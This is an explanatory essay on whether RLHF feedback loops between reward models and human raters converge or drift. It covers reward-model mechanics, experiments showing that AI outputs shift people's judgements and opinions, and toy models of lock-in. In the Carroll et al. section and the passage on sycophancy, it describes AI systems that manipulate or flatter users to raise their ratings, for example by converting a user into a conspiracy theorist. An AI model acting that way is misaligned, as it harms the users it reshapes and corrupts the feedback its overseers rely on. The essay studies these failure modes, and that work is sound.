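# Whether feedback loops between a reward model and its human raters converge or drift

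## How ratings train a reward model and model outputs reach the raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering that steers a system towards a defined goal. Developers use RLHF when they can recognise a good output but cannot write a rule that defines one. For example, in the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers will prefer one of the poems, but there is no correct answer to check them against.

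A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate an output. The policy, the AI system that writes the outputs, then learns to score well on the reward model. People rate the policy's new outputs and the cycle repeats; each pass is called a round. Raters therefore judge outputs that earlier ratings helped to shape, and those outputs may change what the raters like. After many rounds, the whole system might settle into a stable pattern of preferences or keep changing.

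### One round, step by step

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. The account is old for the field but unusually detailed. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, typed a request. The assistant produced two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, with a new pair at each turn, and typically yielded about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. The team discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

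The next step is to fit the reward model. It is itself a language model, with its output end altered so that it returns a single number, the score r, for a reply to a given prompt. No worker ever supplied such a number. The scores come out of the choices, by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose reply a has a score of 2 and reply b has a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses a is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 would raise the chance to 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a reward of 2 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

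Training works backwards from the raters' recorded choices, adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. When output a scores 1 point higher than output b, each rater who picks a widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and each rater who picks b narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These effects cancel when 73 raters in 100 pick a, which is how a difference in score comes to represent a share of raters.

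Then comes the policy. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score higher. With nothing to restrain it, this process tends to find replies that score well for bad reasons, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons and goes wrong on text unlike them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting point:

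total reward = r − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have moved from the ones it started with, and λ scales the penalty for that movement. In Anthropic's runs, the penalty held the policy only weakly to its starting point. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, a tenth of the gap in the example above. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

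In the last step, raters judge the new policy's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that the old ratings are not enough because, once the policy has changed, it produces text unlike anything in the old comparisons, and the reward model has to score outputs it was not trained on. The researchers therefore kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 more times during training. The extra labels mattered for summarising text but not for simpler stylistic tasks.

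### How often developers collect new ratings

Anthropic's team retrained and redeployed its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. The pace has apparently not changed much. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, which describes practice as of 2026, vendors deliver human comparisons in weekly batches under contracts that typically run for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, in 14 stages. Developers want each batch to compare outputs from the model family they are currently training, so raters judge models that earlier ratings helped train.

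These figures describe single campaigns. Leading developers mostly don't disclose how many campaigns they run in a year or how much data they carry over from the previous one. Lambert also notes that nobody outside the companies knows what share of the ratings comes from people rather than from another AI system. The more of the rating an AI system does, the smaller the part people play in the feedback loop.

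Developers usually add new ratings to the old ones instead of replacing them. Bai and colleagues mixed each week's comparisons into their existing data before retraining. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million comparisons from open sources and kept them in the mixture throughout. Data like these, which come from outside the loop and are unaffected by the current model's outputs, are called reference data. They stay fixed while the reward model's other training data change.

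### Two influences, and who feels them

The loop closes only if ratings change the reward model and the outputs it selects change the raters. Developers create the first influence on purpose and measure it constantly. The second is a side effect, and its size can only be determined empirically.

Raters usually encounter the reward model only through the policy's outputs, and they do not see its scores. The most direct contact in Anthropic's project came from rejection sampling, in which the system generated a batch of replies, most often 16, and used the reward model's scores, which the worker did not see, to choose among them before showing the worker any text. Outsiders also have little direct access to reward models because developers have rarely released them, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*.

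Anthropic's results contain a small hint of the second influence. The measured differences between some of its early models were smaller than in a previous test. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled replies, but added that the workers' expectations might have changed because they had by then been dealing mostly with better models. They did not test this, and they gave a change in the pool of workers as another possible cause.

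Paid annotators form a small group with written or spoken instructions, and they see a lot of the model's output. At one point, about 20 people had produced some 80% of Anthropic's comparisons. They repeatedly saw pairs of replies from the newest versions of the model. If taste changes with exposure, one would expect to see it change in these people. But the pool in this project also changed as annotators joined and left. Average ratings can therefore shift either because the same people have come to like different things or because different people are doing the rating.

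Users, by contrast, get no instructions, bring their own questions, and mostly see one reply at a time. Some products ask them to choose between two replies or to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Other signals need no deliberate rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose reward combines a preference model with several models trained on real interactions with the product to predict user behaviour. The preference model has the most weight because the behavioural signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

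Users may see a model's outputs for years, far longer than an annotation contract lasts, and they do so in the course of ordinary life. It is less certain whether this exposure affects the reward model. Lambert points out that some developers use the choices users make in the product to train the next model, while others use them only to compare models. Where annotators supply all the training labels, a chatbot could change the tastes of millions of users without affecting the reward model, except through annotators who use chatbots on their own time. The loop runs only through people who both see the outputs and supply the ratings, so users who dislike the product and leave drop out of it.

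### The assumption of one fixed preference

Standard practice treats each label as a noisy reading of a single, fixed preference, which the reward model is supposed to recover. In the worked example, 27% of raters pick b, the reply with the lower score. They may have been careless or may sincerely like b better, but the Bradley–Terry formula is the same in either case.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes that raters' preferences stay fixed throughout repeated training. It divides training into batches, numbered t. In each batch the current policies write pairs of replies, and the label for each pair is a weighted coin flip with probability P*. The policies carry the subscript t because they change from batch to batch, but P* has no subscript, so the same pair has the same label probabilities in the last batch as in the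 first. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also assumes fixed preferences, with one underlying Bradley–Terry model behind every label.

RLHF inherits its idea of reward from the control problems in which reinforcement learning developed, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Lambert and colleagues argue that human preferences don't work this way. They say RLHF tacitly assumes that a reward function is still a suitable target when preferences shift over time and between contexts. They also suspect that preferences shift while a person labels many examples in a row, although training treats those labels as independent. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* states outright that preferences "drift during and after labeling". Drift here means only that preferences change, by any amount and in any direction. These arguments draw on other fields and on experience,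 and none includes a measurement of how much a rater changes between two rounds of RLHF.

Over one six-week contract with fixed instructions, a constant preference may well be a good enough approximation. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the formula's predicted probabilities matched the workers' actual choices very closely, but this doesn't show whether the same scores would fit next year's raters. The team's final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the earliest comparisons, 70% on the rejection-sampling ones and 67% on the latest. Bai and colleagues took this to mean that good replies are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, which is plausible. However, raters whose standards had changed along the way could produce a similar decline, and nobody could separate the two causes from these figures alone.

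### A loop with fixed preferences and a loop without

A feedback loop can arise even if raters' preferences never change. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the replies that people compared, even with unlimited data. Each reply is scored by comparison with other replies, so its score can change if those other replies change.

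For example, three equal groups of raters might judge replies A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each group's ranking is consistent and never changes. Across all the raters, though, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the raters compare most often.

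Suppose the policy at first produces mostly A and B, and occasionally C. The fitted reward model scores A above B by 0.69, with C halfway between them. After developers train the policy on those scores, it produces mostly A and C, and they refit the reward model on the new comparisons alone. The refitted model ranks C first, B second and A last, so B now scores above A even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The next round puts B first, the one after that puts A first again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

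The circle depends on discarding the old comparisons. If all the pairs appear equally often, the three scores are equal, and a developer who keeps earlier data would at least reduce the swing. Munos and colleagues instead propose replacing the reward model with a model that takes both replies as input and predicts the winner. Its predictions are far less sensitive to which policy wrote the replies.

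Only the data change in this first kind of loop, while in the second kind the raters' preferences change too. P* then needs its own subscript, because its value in each round depends partly on what the raters saw in earlier rounds. Developers could check which kind they have by asking the same raters to judge a fixed set of reply pairs again every few rounds. The share of raters preferring each reply should stay the same, apart from chance, if preferences are fixed. A larger change would mean that the raters' preferences have changed, and collecting more comparisons would not recover the preference that the first reward model learned.

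## Whether model outputs change what people prefer

A developer who ran that check and found that the raters' choices had changed would still have to work out why. The raters might have learned a fact. For example, someone who wants accurate cooking advice may at first pick the reply that recommends keeping tomatoes in the fridge, then read in a chatbot's answer that cold dulls their flavour, and pick the other reply next time. She still wants accurate advice, and would switch back if the claim turned out to be wrong. Or the change might be temporary, as when a short reply seems curt after an hour of long ones but not the next morning. It makes sense to say that the raters' preferences have changed only if their new choices last after some time away from the model and nothing they have learned explains them.

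The recorded label looks the same in all of these cases, and any of them can complete the feedback loop. Even a passing effect that wears off overnight could affect every label annotators give, because they read the model's outputs in the same hour as they rate them. To build up from one round to the next, though, the effect has to last until the next batch, about a week later under the contracts Lambert describes.

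### From human judgements to a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the link directly in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

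The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and ran it on 300 new arrays. It labelled 65% of them as more sad. A fresh group of 50 people did the task alone for 150 trials and, after some early practice, showed no bias towards either answer. For another 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. They did so in about a third of the trials where the classifier disagreed with them.

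The answers people gave before seeing the classifier's output for an array are more telling. "More sad" made up 51% of these answers in the first 50 trials with the classifier and 61% in the last 50. The average over all 300 trials was 56%, compared with 50% at baseline, an effect size of d = 0.84. Cohen's d is the difference between averages divided by the spread in the data, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

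Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with people to test whether humans alone would produce the same escalation. Fifty people studied the first group's answers to 100 arrays, then judged ten new arrays each. They called 55% of the new arrays more sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another 50 people then did the 300 trials alongside these human answers, and their own rate of "more sad" answers rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

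The human answers leaned less than the classifier's, so participants had less of a lean to pick up, and the result doesn't show that people resist each other's influence. Participants' beliefs about the source also affected how much their answers shifted. When the researchers passed off the human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" rose from 49% to 55% over the session. When they passed off the classifier's answers as a person's, the share rose less than half as much as it had when the answers were labeled truthfully. Annotators know they are rating a machine, so if this effect carries over to their work, that knowledge makes them easier to influence.

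The classifier leaned further than the people who had trained it because their answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels but switched 3% of them to create a lean, the classifier also leaned by 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point lean, it labelled every array "more sad". Any system that has to give one answer would be expected to do this, because if nothing in the picture helps and 53% of the labels are "more sad", always answering "more sad" is right most often.

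A reward model can represent a 53–47 split between two replies as a score gap of 0.12 and predict 53% again, without committing to either reply. The policy trained on those scores more or less has to commit. Under the penalty formula given earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two replies by exp(gap/λ). With a λ of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 turns an even split into about 77–23. With the 0.001 that Anthropic used, the policy would choose the favoured reply almost every time if training reached its optimum, which real training does not. Raters with a slight preference may therefore see outputs that strongly favour it.

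This experiment changed a perceptual judgement that has a right answer, and nobody came to prefer sad faces. The change looks even more like learning in a companion experiment, where 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving display were travelling to the right, working alongside simple hand-written programs. One program overestimated by about 25 points. People who worked with it went from overestimating by 0.6 points to overestimating by 2.7, and by 5.0 in a longer follow-up with 50 new participants. Among people who worked with a program that was always correct, the average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Again, participants gave their estimates before seeing the program's, so they were not copying. They seem to have used its past answers as evidence about how to read the display, and the biased program's answers were misleading. Glickman and Sharot note that this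 can be rational if people think the AI is better at the task than they are. By the distinction above, the bias they picked up is a learned fact that is false.

Their last main experiment tested a social judgement using a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. Participants looked at six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that looked at fractals instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%, and the difference between the two groups' changes was d = 0.46. This too could be a change in belief about who holds such jobs, and it is hard to see it as a change in taste.

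The experiment also covers only one and a half turns of the feedback loop. The first group's answers trained the classifier, but no model was trained on the last group's answers. The two groups were different people, so no one taught a model and then learned from it, as an annotator does. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the shift lasts, which they name as a question for further research.

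They repeated the dot and image results themselves with new participants. Related experiments point the same way, though they are not replications. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes a simulated medical task in which people sorted tissue images with a biased adviser and went on making its errors when they worked without it. This is better evidence of a lasting change than a test with the adviser still present, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last a week. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. But the study compared choices made before the recommendations with choices made with them, so people may have taken the advice without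 changing their preferences.

### Writing assistants and later opinions

The next group of experiments deals with opinions, which are closer to preferences because they have no correct answer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that proposed the next words whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

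The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their writing by an average of d = 0.5. People with the favourable version were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical version had a matching effect in the other direction. Part of the shift came from paid participants accepting whatever let them finish fastest, since the quickest writers moved most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still moved by d = 0.34, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help from the assistant.

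In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant. The effect on opinion was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the text. A shift of 0.22 would move an average person to roughly the 59th percentile of the control group. That is small for one person, but it came from a six-minute task.

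The kind of change is less clear. The suggestions may have contained arguments that people hadn't thought of, in which case they learned something. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because persuasion by argument should build up over the course of a post, and the tilt was there from the first sentence. They also consider self-perception, the theory that people work out what they think partly from what they see themselves do. People who had just written in favour of social media may have concluded that they like it. The evidence for this is indirect, and Jakesch and colleagues say that the mechanism needs more research. Another possibility is that people had the benefits of social media in mind during the survey because they had just spent five minutes on them, and might not have had them in mind the next day.

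The researchers called the shift "likely transient" and measured it once, in the same session. Later, 1,469 people from the experiment and its pilots came back for a debriefing, which explained the findings and invited comments. If the debriefing had included one more question about social media before the explanation, it would have served as a delayed follow-up with a very good response rate. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team saw the effect again on another topic and had begun to study how long it lasts.

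*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., March 2026), a larger successor to the 2023 study, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes in a survey after the task again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People may hold firmer views on these than on social media, which helps answer the doubt that the 2023 result applied only to weakly held views. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that his team had warned participants before and after the task, and that their attitudes still shifted.

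The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* that biased suggestions shifted opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. This figure is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. If it holds up, self-perception can't be the only mechanism, because people who rejected the suggestions couldn't have inferred their opinions from having used them.

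In the 2023 study, the researchers gave the assistant a fixed slant through their instructions and did not train a later model on the survey answers. Jakesch and colleagues point out, however, that people publish what they write with an assistant, and that this text may end up in the next assistant's training data. This feedback would bypass the reward model and would occur even if the writers' opinions had not changed.

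### When the text changes and the writer may not have

What people write with an assistant can differ from what they later think, and that difference matters when interpreting a newer paper with much gloomier findings. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 let it write much of the essay. An AI system sorted the essays into for, against and neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

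The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness, or little desire to write about it, might both rely on the chatbot and end up with a neutral essay. The light users' essays resembled those of the control group, which is equally consistent with an effect of heavy use and with self-selection. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer holds a neutral view. Abdulhai and colleagues take the result to mean that the essays fail to convey what users actually think, not that users changed their minds.

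In their other comparison, the researchers had three language models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models followed an expert's comments, which the students had also used to revise the same essays. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made large changes that mostly went in the same direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion. This is good evidence that model outputs have their own style and slant, but it can't show that anyone's preferences changed, because the writers never saw these revisions.

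In the essay experiment, heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group found theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. If a product collects only a thumbs-up, it records their satisfaction, but the reward model gets no data on the loss of voice.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional reviewing. They compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human-written and one that it classified as written by a language model. Scores were slightly higher in the machine-written reviews, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 (the paper's abstract reports a difference of a full point, which these averages don't support). The machine-written reviews also reflected different standards, with far more comments on reproducibility and fewer on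 clarity. The rating standard changed here because reviewers handed the job to a model, whose criteria replaced their own. Annotators who quietly use a chatbot to do their comparisons would have the same effect on a reward model, even if their own preferences stayed the same.

### What is missing between these people and working raters

The theoretical literature relies heavily on these results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites both the essay study and the 2023 writing-assistant experiment to support the premise that exposure changes what users find desirable. But the 2023 experiment is evidence about opinions on a public question, and the essay study is mostly evidence about text. Reward models learn from people's comparisons between outputs, and neither study had people compare the same two outputs before and after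 exposure.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, comes closer to testing whether outputs change preferences. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, found that sycophantic replies increased users' trust in the AI and their preference for it, according to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026). A preference between kinds of output is relevant here, but people may have liked flattery before the chatbot supplied it. In that case their preference would not have changed, and P* would not need a subscript.

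Glickman and Sharot, Jakesch and colleagues, and Abdulhai and colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people do paid online studies. Similar crowdworkers supplied Anthropic's comparisons, so the choice of participants limits these studies less than the task does. An annotator follows instructions about what makes a reply good, which might keep her judgement stable, but she also reads far more output than anyone does in a six-minute task, which might gradually change it. None of these experiments followed working annotators over months, so they don't show which effect is stronger. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the earlier evidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, saying that most of it comes from laboratories and covers the AI's influence on people but not people's influence on the AI.

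The evidence makes a short-lived effect on ratings quite plausible, but a lasting change in what annotators prefer is only a reasonable guess. A developer could test for a lasting change by extending the repeated check on fixed pairs of replies. Half of the annotators, chosen at random, would work with outputs from the current model and half with outputs from an older one. Everyone would judge the same fixed pairs at the start, at the end, and again after a few weeks away from both models' outputs. Any difference between the groups at the end would be due to what they had read, and any difference that remained after the break would be more than a passing effect. To rule out the effect of facts learned from the outputs, the developer could use pairs that differ only in style, or tell both groups the relevant facts before the last test.

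## What "converge" and "drift" can mean

Raters' preferences could change for good in every round and still settle, provided the changes shrink fast enough. People usually call this convergence, but the word can stand for four different claims about a loop:

- The state stops moving.
- The probabilities of the possible states stop changing, even if the state itself keeps moving.
- The outcome is the same wherever the loop starts.
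- The outcome is close to what raters preferred before the loop began, or to what they would endorse on reflection.

Only the last claim bears on whether anybody would want the outcome.

### Small loops that settle, wander or lock in

Suppose raters differ only in whether they prefer short or long replies. The state can then be a single number, the share of raters who prefer long replies. (A realistic state would also include the parameters of the reward model and the policy.) If that share moves halfway towards 80% in every round, a loop that starts at 40% goes to 60%, 70%, 75% and so on, approaching 80%. This is a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. The loop would also approach 80% if it started at 10% or 100%.

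So this loop converges, but the share of raters who prefer long replies doubles. Their preferences have drifted in the sense that they end up 40 points from where they started, but not in the sense of moving without limit.

Only a quantity that can keep growing, such as length, can move without limit. If the policy always writes replies 10% longer than raters currently like, and raters come to like the length they read, a preferred length of 100 words grows to about 260 after ten rounds and 670 after twenty. Real raters would presumably lose patience eventually. A share can't grow past 100%, but it can keep rising and falling.

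Chance can produce that kind of movement. Suppose the raters always share the same taste. In each round, they have a 30% chance of switching to long replies if they prefer short ones, and a 10% chance of switching back if they prefer long ones. If they start out preferring short replies, the probability that they prefer long ones is 30% after one round, 48% after two and 59% after three, and it approaches 75%. The distribution with 75% on long and 25% on short is stationary, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged, because the probability of a switch is 7.5% in each direction (10% of 75% and 30% of 25%). The raters' taste still keeps changing, in about 15 of every 100 rounds, even after a thousand rounds.

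Other loops settle in a state that depends on how they began. In one example, the policy learns to favour whichever style wins most of the latest comparisons, and the raters then move halfway towards unanimous agreement with it. At the start, 52% of raters prefer long replies, and the first batch contains 100 comparisons from randomly chosen raters. Long replies will probably win, but there is about a 31% chance that they get fewer than 50 votes. If that happens, the policy favours short replies, and the share of raters who prefer long ones falls to 26%. The next batch then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of putting long replies back in front, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

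This is lock-in, meaning that an early accident determines the outcome the loop converges to and later rounds do not undo it. It is also a collapse to one kind of output. If the policy stops writing long replies, raters never get to choose one, and the reward model receives no new evidence in their favour. A proof that a loop converges therefore doesn't rule out either problem. A proof that it reaches the same outcome from every starting point rules out lock-in, but that outcome could still be a collapse.

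A loop that reaches the same outcome from every start also has a drawback, because its outcome doesn't depend on what its raters originally wanted. If one group of raters starts at 20% and another at 90%, and both end at the same share, at least one group must have moved 35 percentage points or more. If a loop never changed anyone's preferences, its outcome would depend entirely on where the raters started. Developers can reduce this tradeoff by permanently keeping ratings from before the loop in the training data, so that later rounds can't erase their influence on the reward model.

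### Two things called a "preference distribution"

The claim that a loop reaches a stable distribution of preferences is ambiguous in another way. The distribution can be the spread of preferences across people at one time, such as 60% of raters preferring long replies and 40% preferring short ones. It can also be the probability of each state that a single loop may be in.

Raters who split 60–40 in every round disagree a great deal, but the loop's state is certain. In the random example above, the raters agree completely in every round, but the state is uncertain, with a 75% chance that they all prefer long replies and a 25% chance that they all prefer short ones.

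The stationary distribution of a Markov chain over loop states gives the probability of each state. Each state includes every rater's preferences, so this is a distribution over possible spreads of opinion, and it can stay constant while the actual spread changes every week.

Raters' opinions can stop changing without the raters agreeing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts two classic models of social influence. In DeGroot's model (1974), everyone repeatedly averages their own opinion with their neighbours', and under mild conditions the whole group reaches a consensus. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model (1990), people also stay partly attached to their first opinion, and the group usually settles into lasting disagreement. For example, suppose two raters put their liking for long replies at 20 and 80 out of 100. With equal averaging,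 both end at 50. If each instead gives half the weight to the average of their current opinions and half to their own first opinion, they end at 35 and 65.

### Averages over loops that nobody runs

The probability of a state is easiest to picture as the share of many imagined loops, all with the same rules and the same start, that are in that state. In the lock-in example, about 69% of these loops end with every rater preferring long replies, and 31% end with every rater preferring short ones. The average share of raters who end up preferring long replies is therefore about 69%, but in each loop the share is either 0% or 100%. A developer has only one loop, so they would see one of these extremes rather than the average.

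Averaging over time instead helps only if the loop switches often enough. If the chances of switching in the random example were a hundred times smaller, 0.3% and 0.1% per round, the stationary distribution would still be 75–25. But at one round a week, a taste for short replies would last more than six years on average, and a taste for long ones about 19 years. Over a six-week contract that began with short replies, the chance of seeing any switch would be about 2%. The developer would have replaced the model, the instructions and most of the annotators, and so changed the rules of the loop, long before the averages meant much.

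A larger pool of raters averages out personal quirks, but not the effect of a shared model on all of them. If 100 raters each independently had a 75% chance of preferring long replies, the share who did would typically be about 4 points away from 75%. But raters who read the same policy's outputs don't vary independently. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two raters' preferences, the typical distance is 14 points, the same as for about nine independent raters. With 10,000 raters at that correlation, it would still be almost 14 points.

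### Preferences that an AI system can change

Claiming that a loop ends somewhere good requires a standard of what is good. People's preferences are the obvious standard, but the loop may have changed them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and one reward function.

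They then add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect which θ comes next. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what someone wants. But their model can include such changes, because methods that learn rewards from people can't reliably separate beliefs from preferences.

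In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Without further exposure, he changes back. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, three steps of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and three steps of being left alone total 30. A system that maximises the total therefore converts him. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so a system that looked only two steps ahead would leave him alone.

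Original Bob would score the three steps of exposure at −300, and converted Bob would score them at 300. No plan is best by both sets of preferences, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The feedback loop still converges, because Bob changes once, stays changed, and gives the system the highest rating from then on. A developer who checked only that current ratings were high and stable would consider the system a success.

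Putting Bob's preferences into the state is a sensible way to predict how he will change, and once the system's policy is fixed, the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain. But to write one reward function for the enlarged state, somebody still has to decide whether to score each step by his past, present or future preferences.

### Eight standards and what each one costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

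| Standard | Preferences that score each step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping people to improve on that course |
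| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, but the AI may not alter their course | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Weakens the AI, and some influence pays off within one step |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

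They place standard RLHF close to the final standard, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They admit that this stretches the idea of a changed preference when the change happens within a single reply. The comparison seems more natural across rounds, because developers fit each new reward model to raters whom earlier outputs have already influenced, so the standard changes as the raters do.

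Freezing the first reward model would amount to using the initial standard, which judges the system by a person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will draw him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in too, although it need not result from an accident. Retraining may not change this, because Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is. The initial standard can also push people to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Under the initial standard, an AI assistant should push him to become one and keep pushing after he has come to hate it.

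The real-time standard can also favour influence that a person never prefers. A person might give 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she feels better about everything, and gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She would rather be left alone in both frames of mind, but a system that maximises the running total will keep influencing her, because that yields 20 a step instead of 5. A reward model trained on comparisons couldn't detect this increase, because the gap between the two options is 5 in both frames of mind.

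Unambiguous desirability avoids harm as judged by any preferences the person might come to have. For Bob, it permits only leaving him alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues then apply all of Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she assigns a nudge a reward of −100. Once energised, she assigns it 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired again. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, yet any rule that looks only at the states, probabilities and rewards must treat the two alike. A convergence theorem for the loop uses only this kind of information, so it can't distinguish a good change from a bad one either.

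### Before the loop, without the loop, or on reflection

One version of the privileged standard is what raters "would endorse on reflection." Philosophers had described an ideal observer who is fully informed and impartial, and in 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a real person in such a condition, so nobody can collect the ratings.

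Developers can at least record what raters prefer before the loop begins, but the answers depend partly on how they ask. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing this. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Preferences also vary according to whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. To measure drift from the start, developers should therefore ask the same question in the same format before the loop begins and again later.

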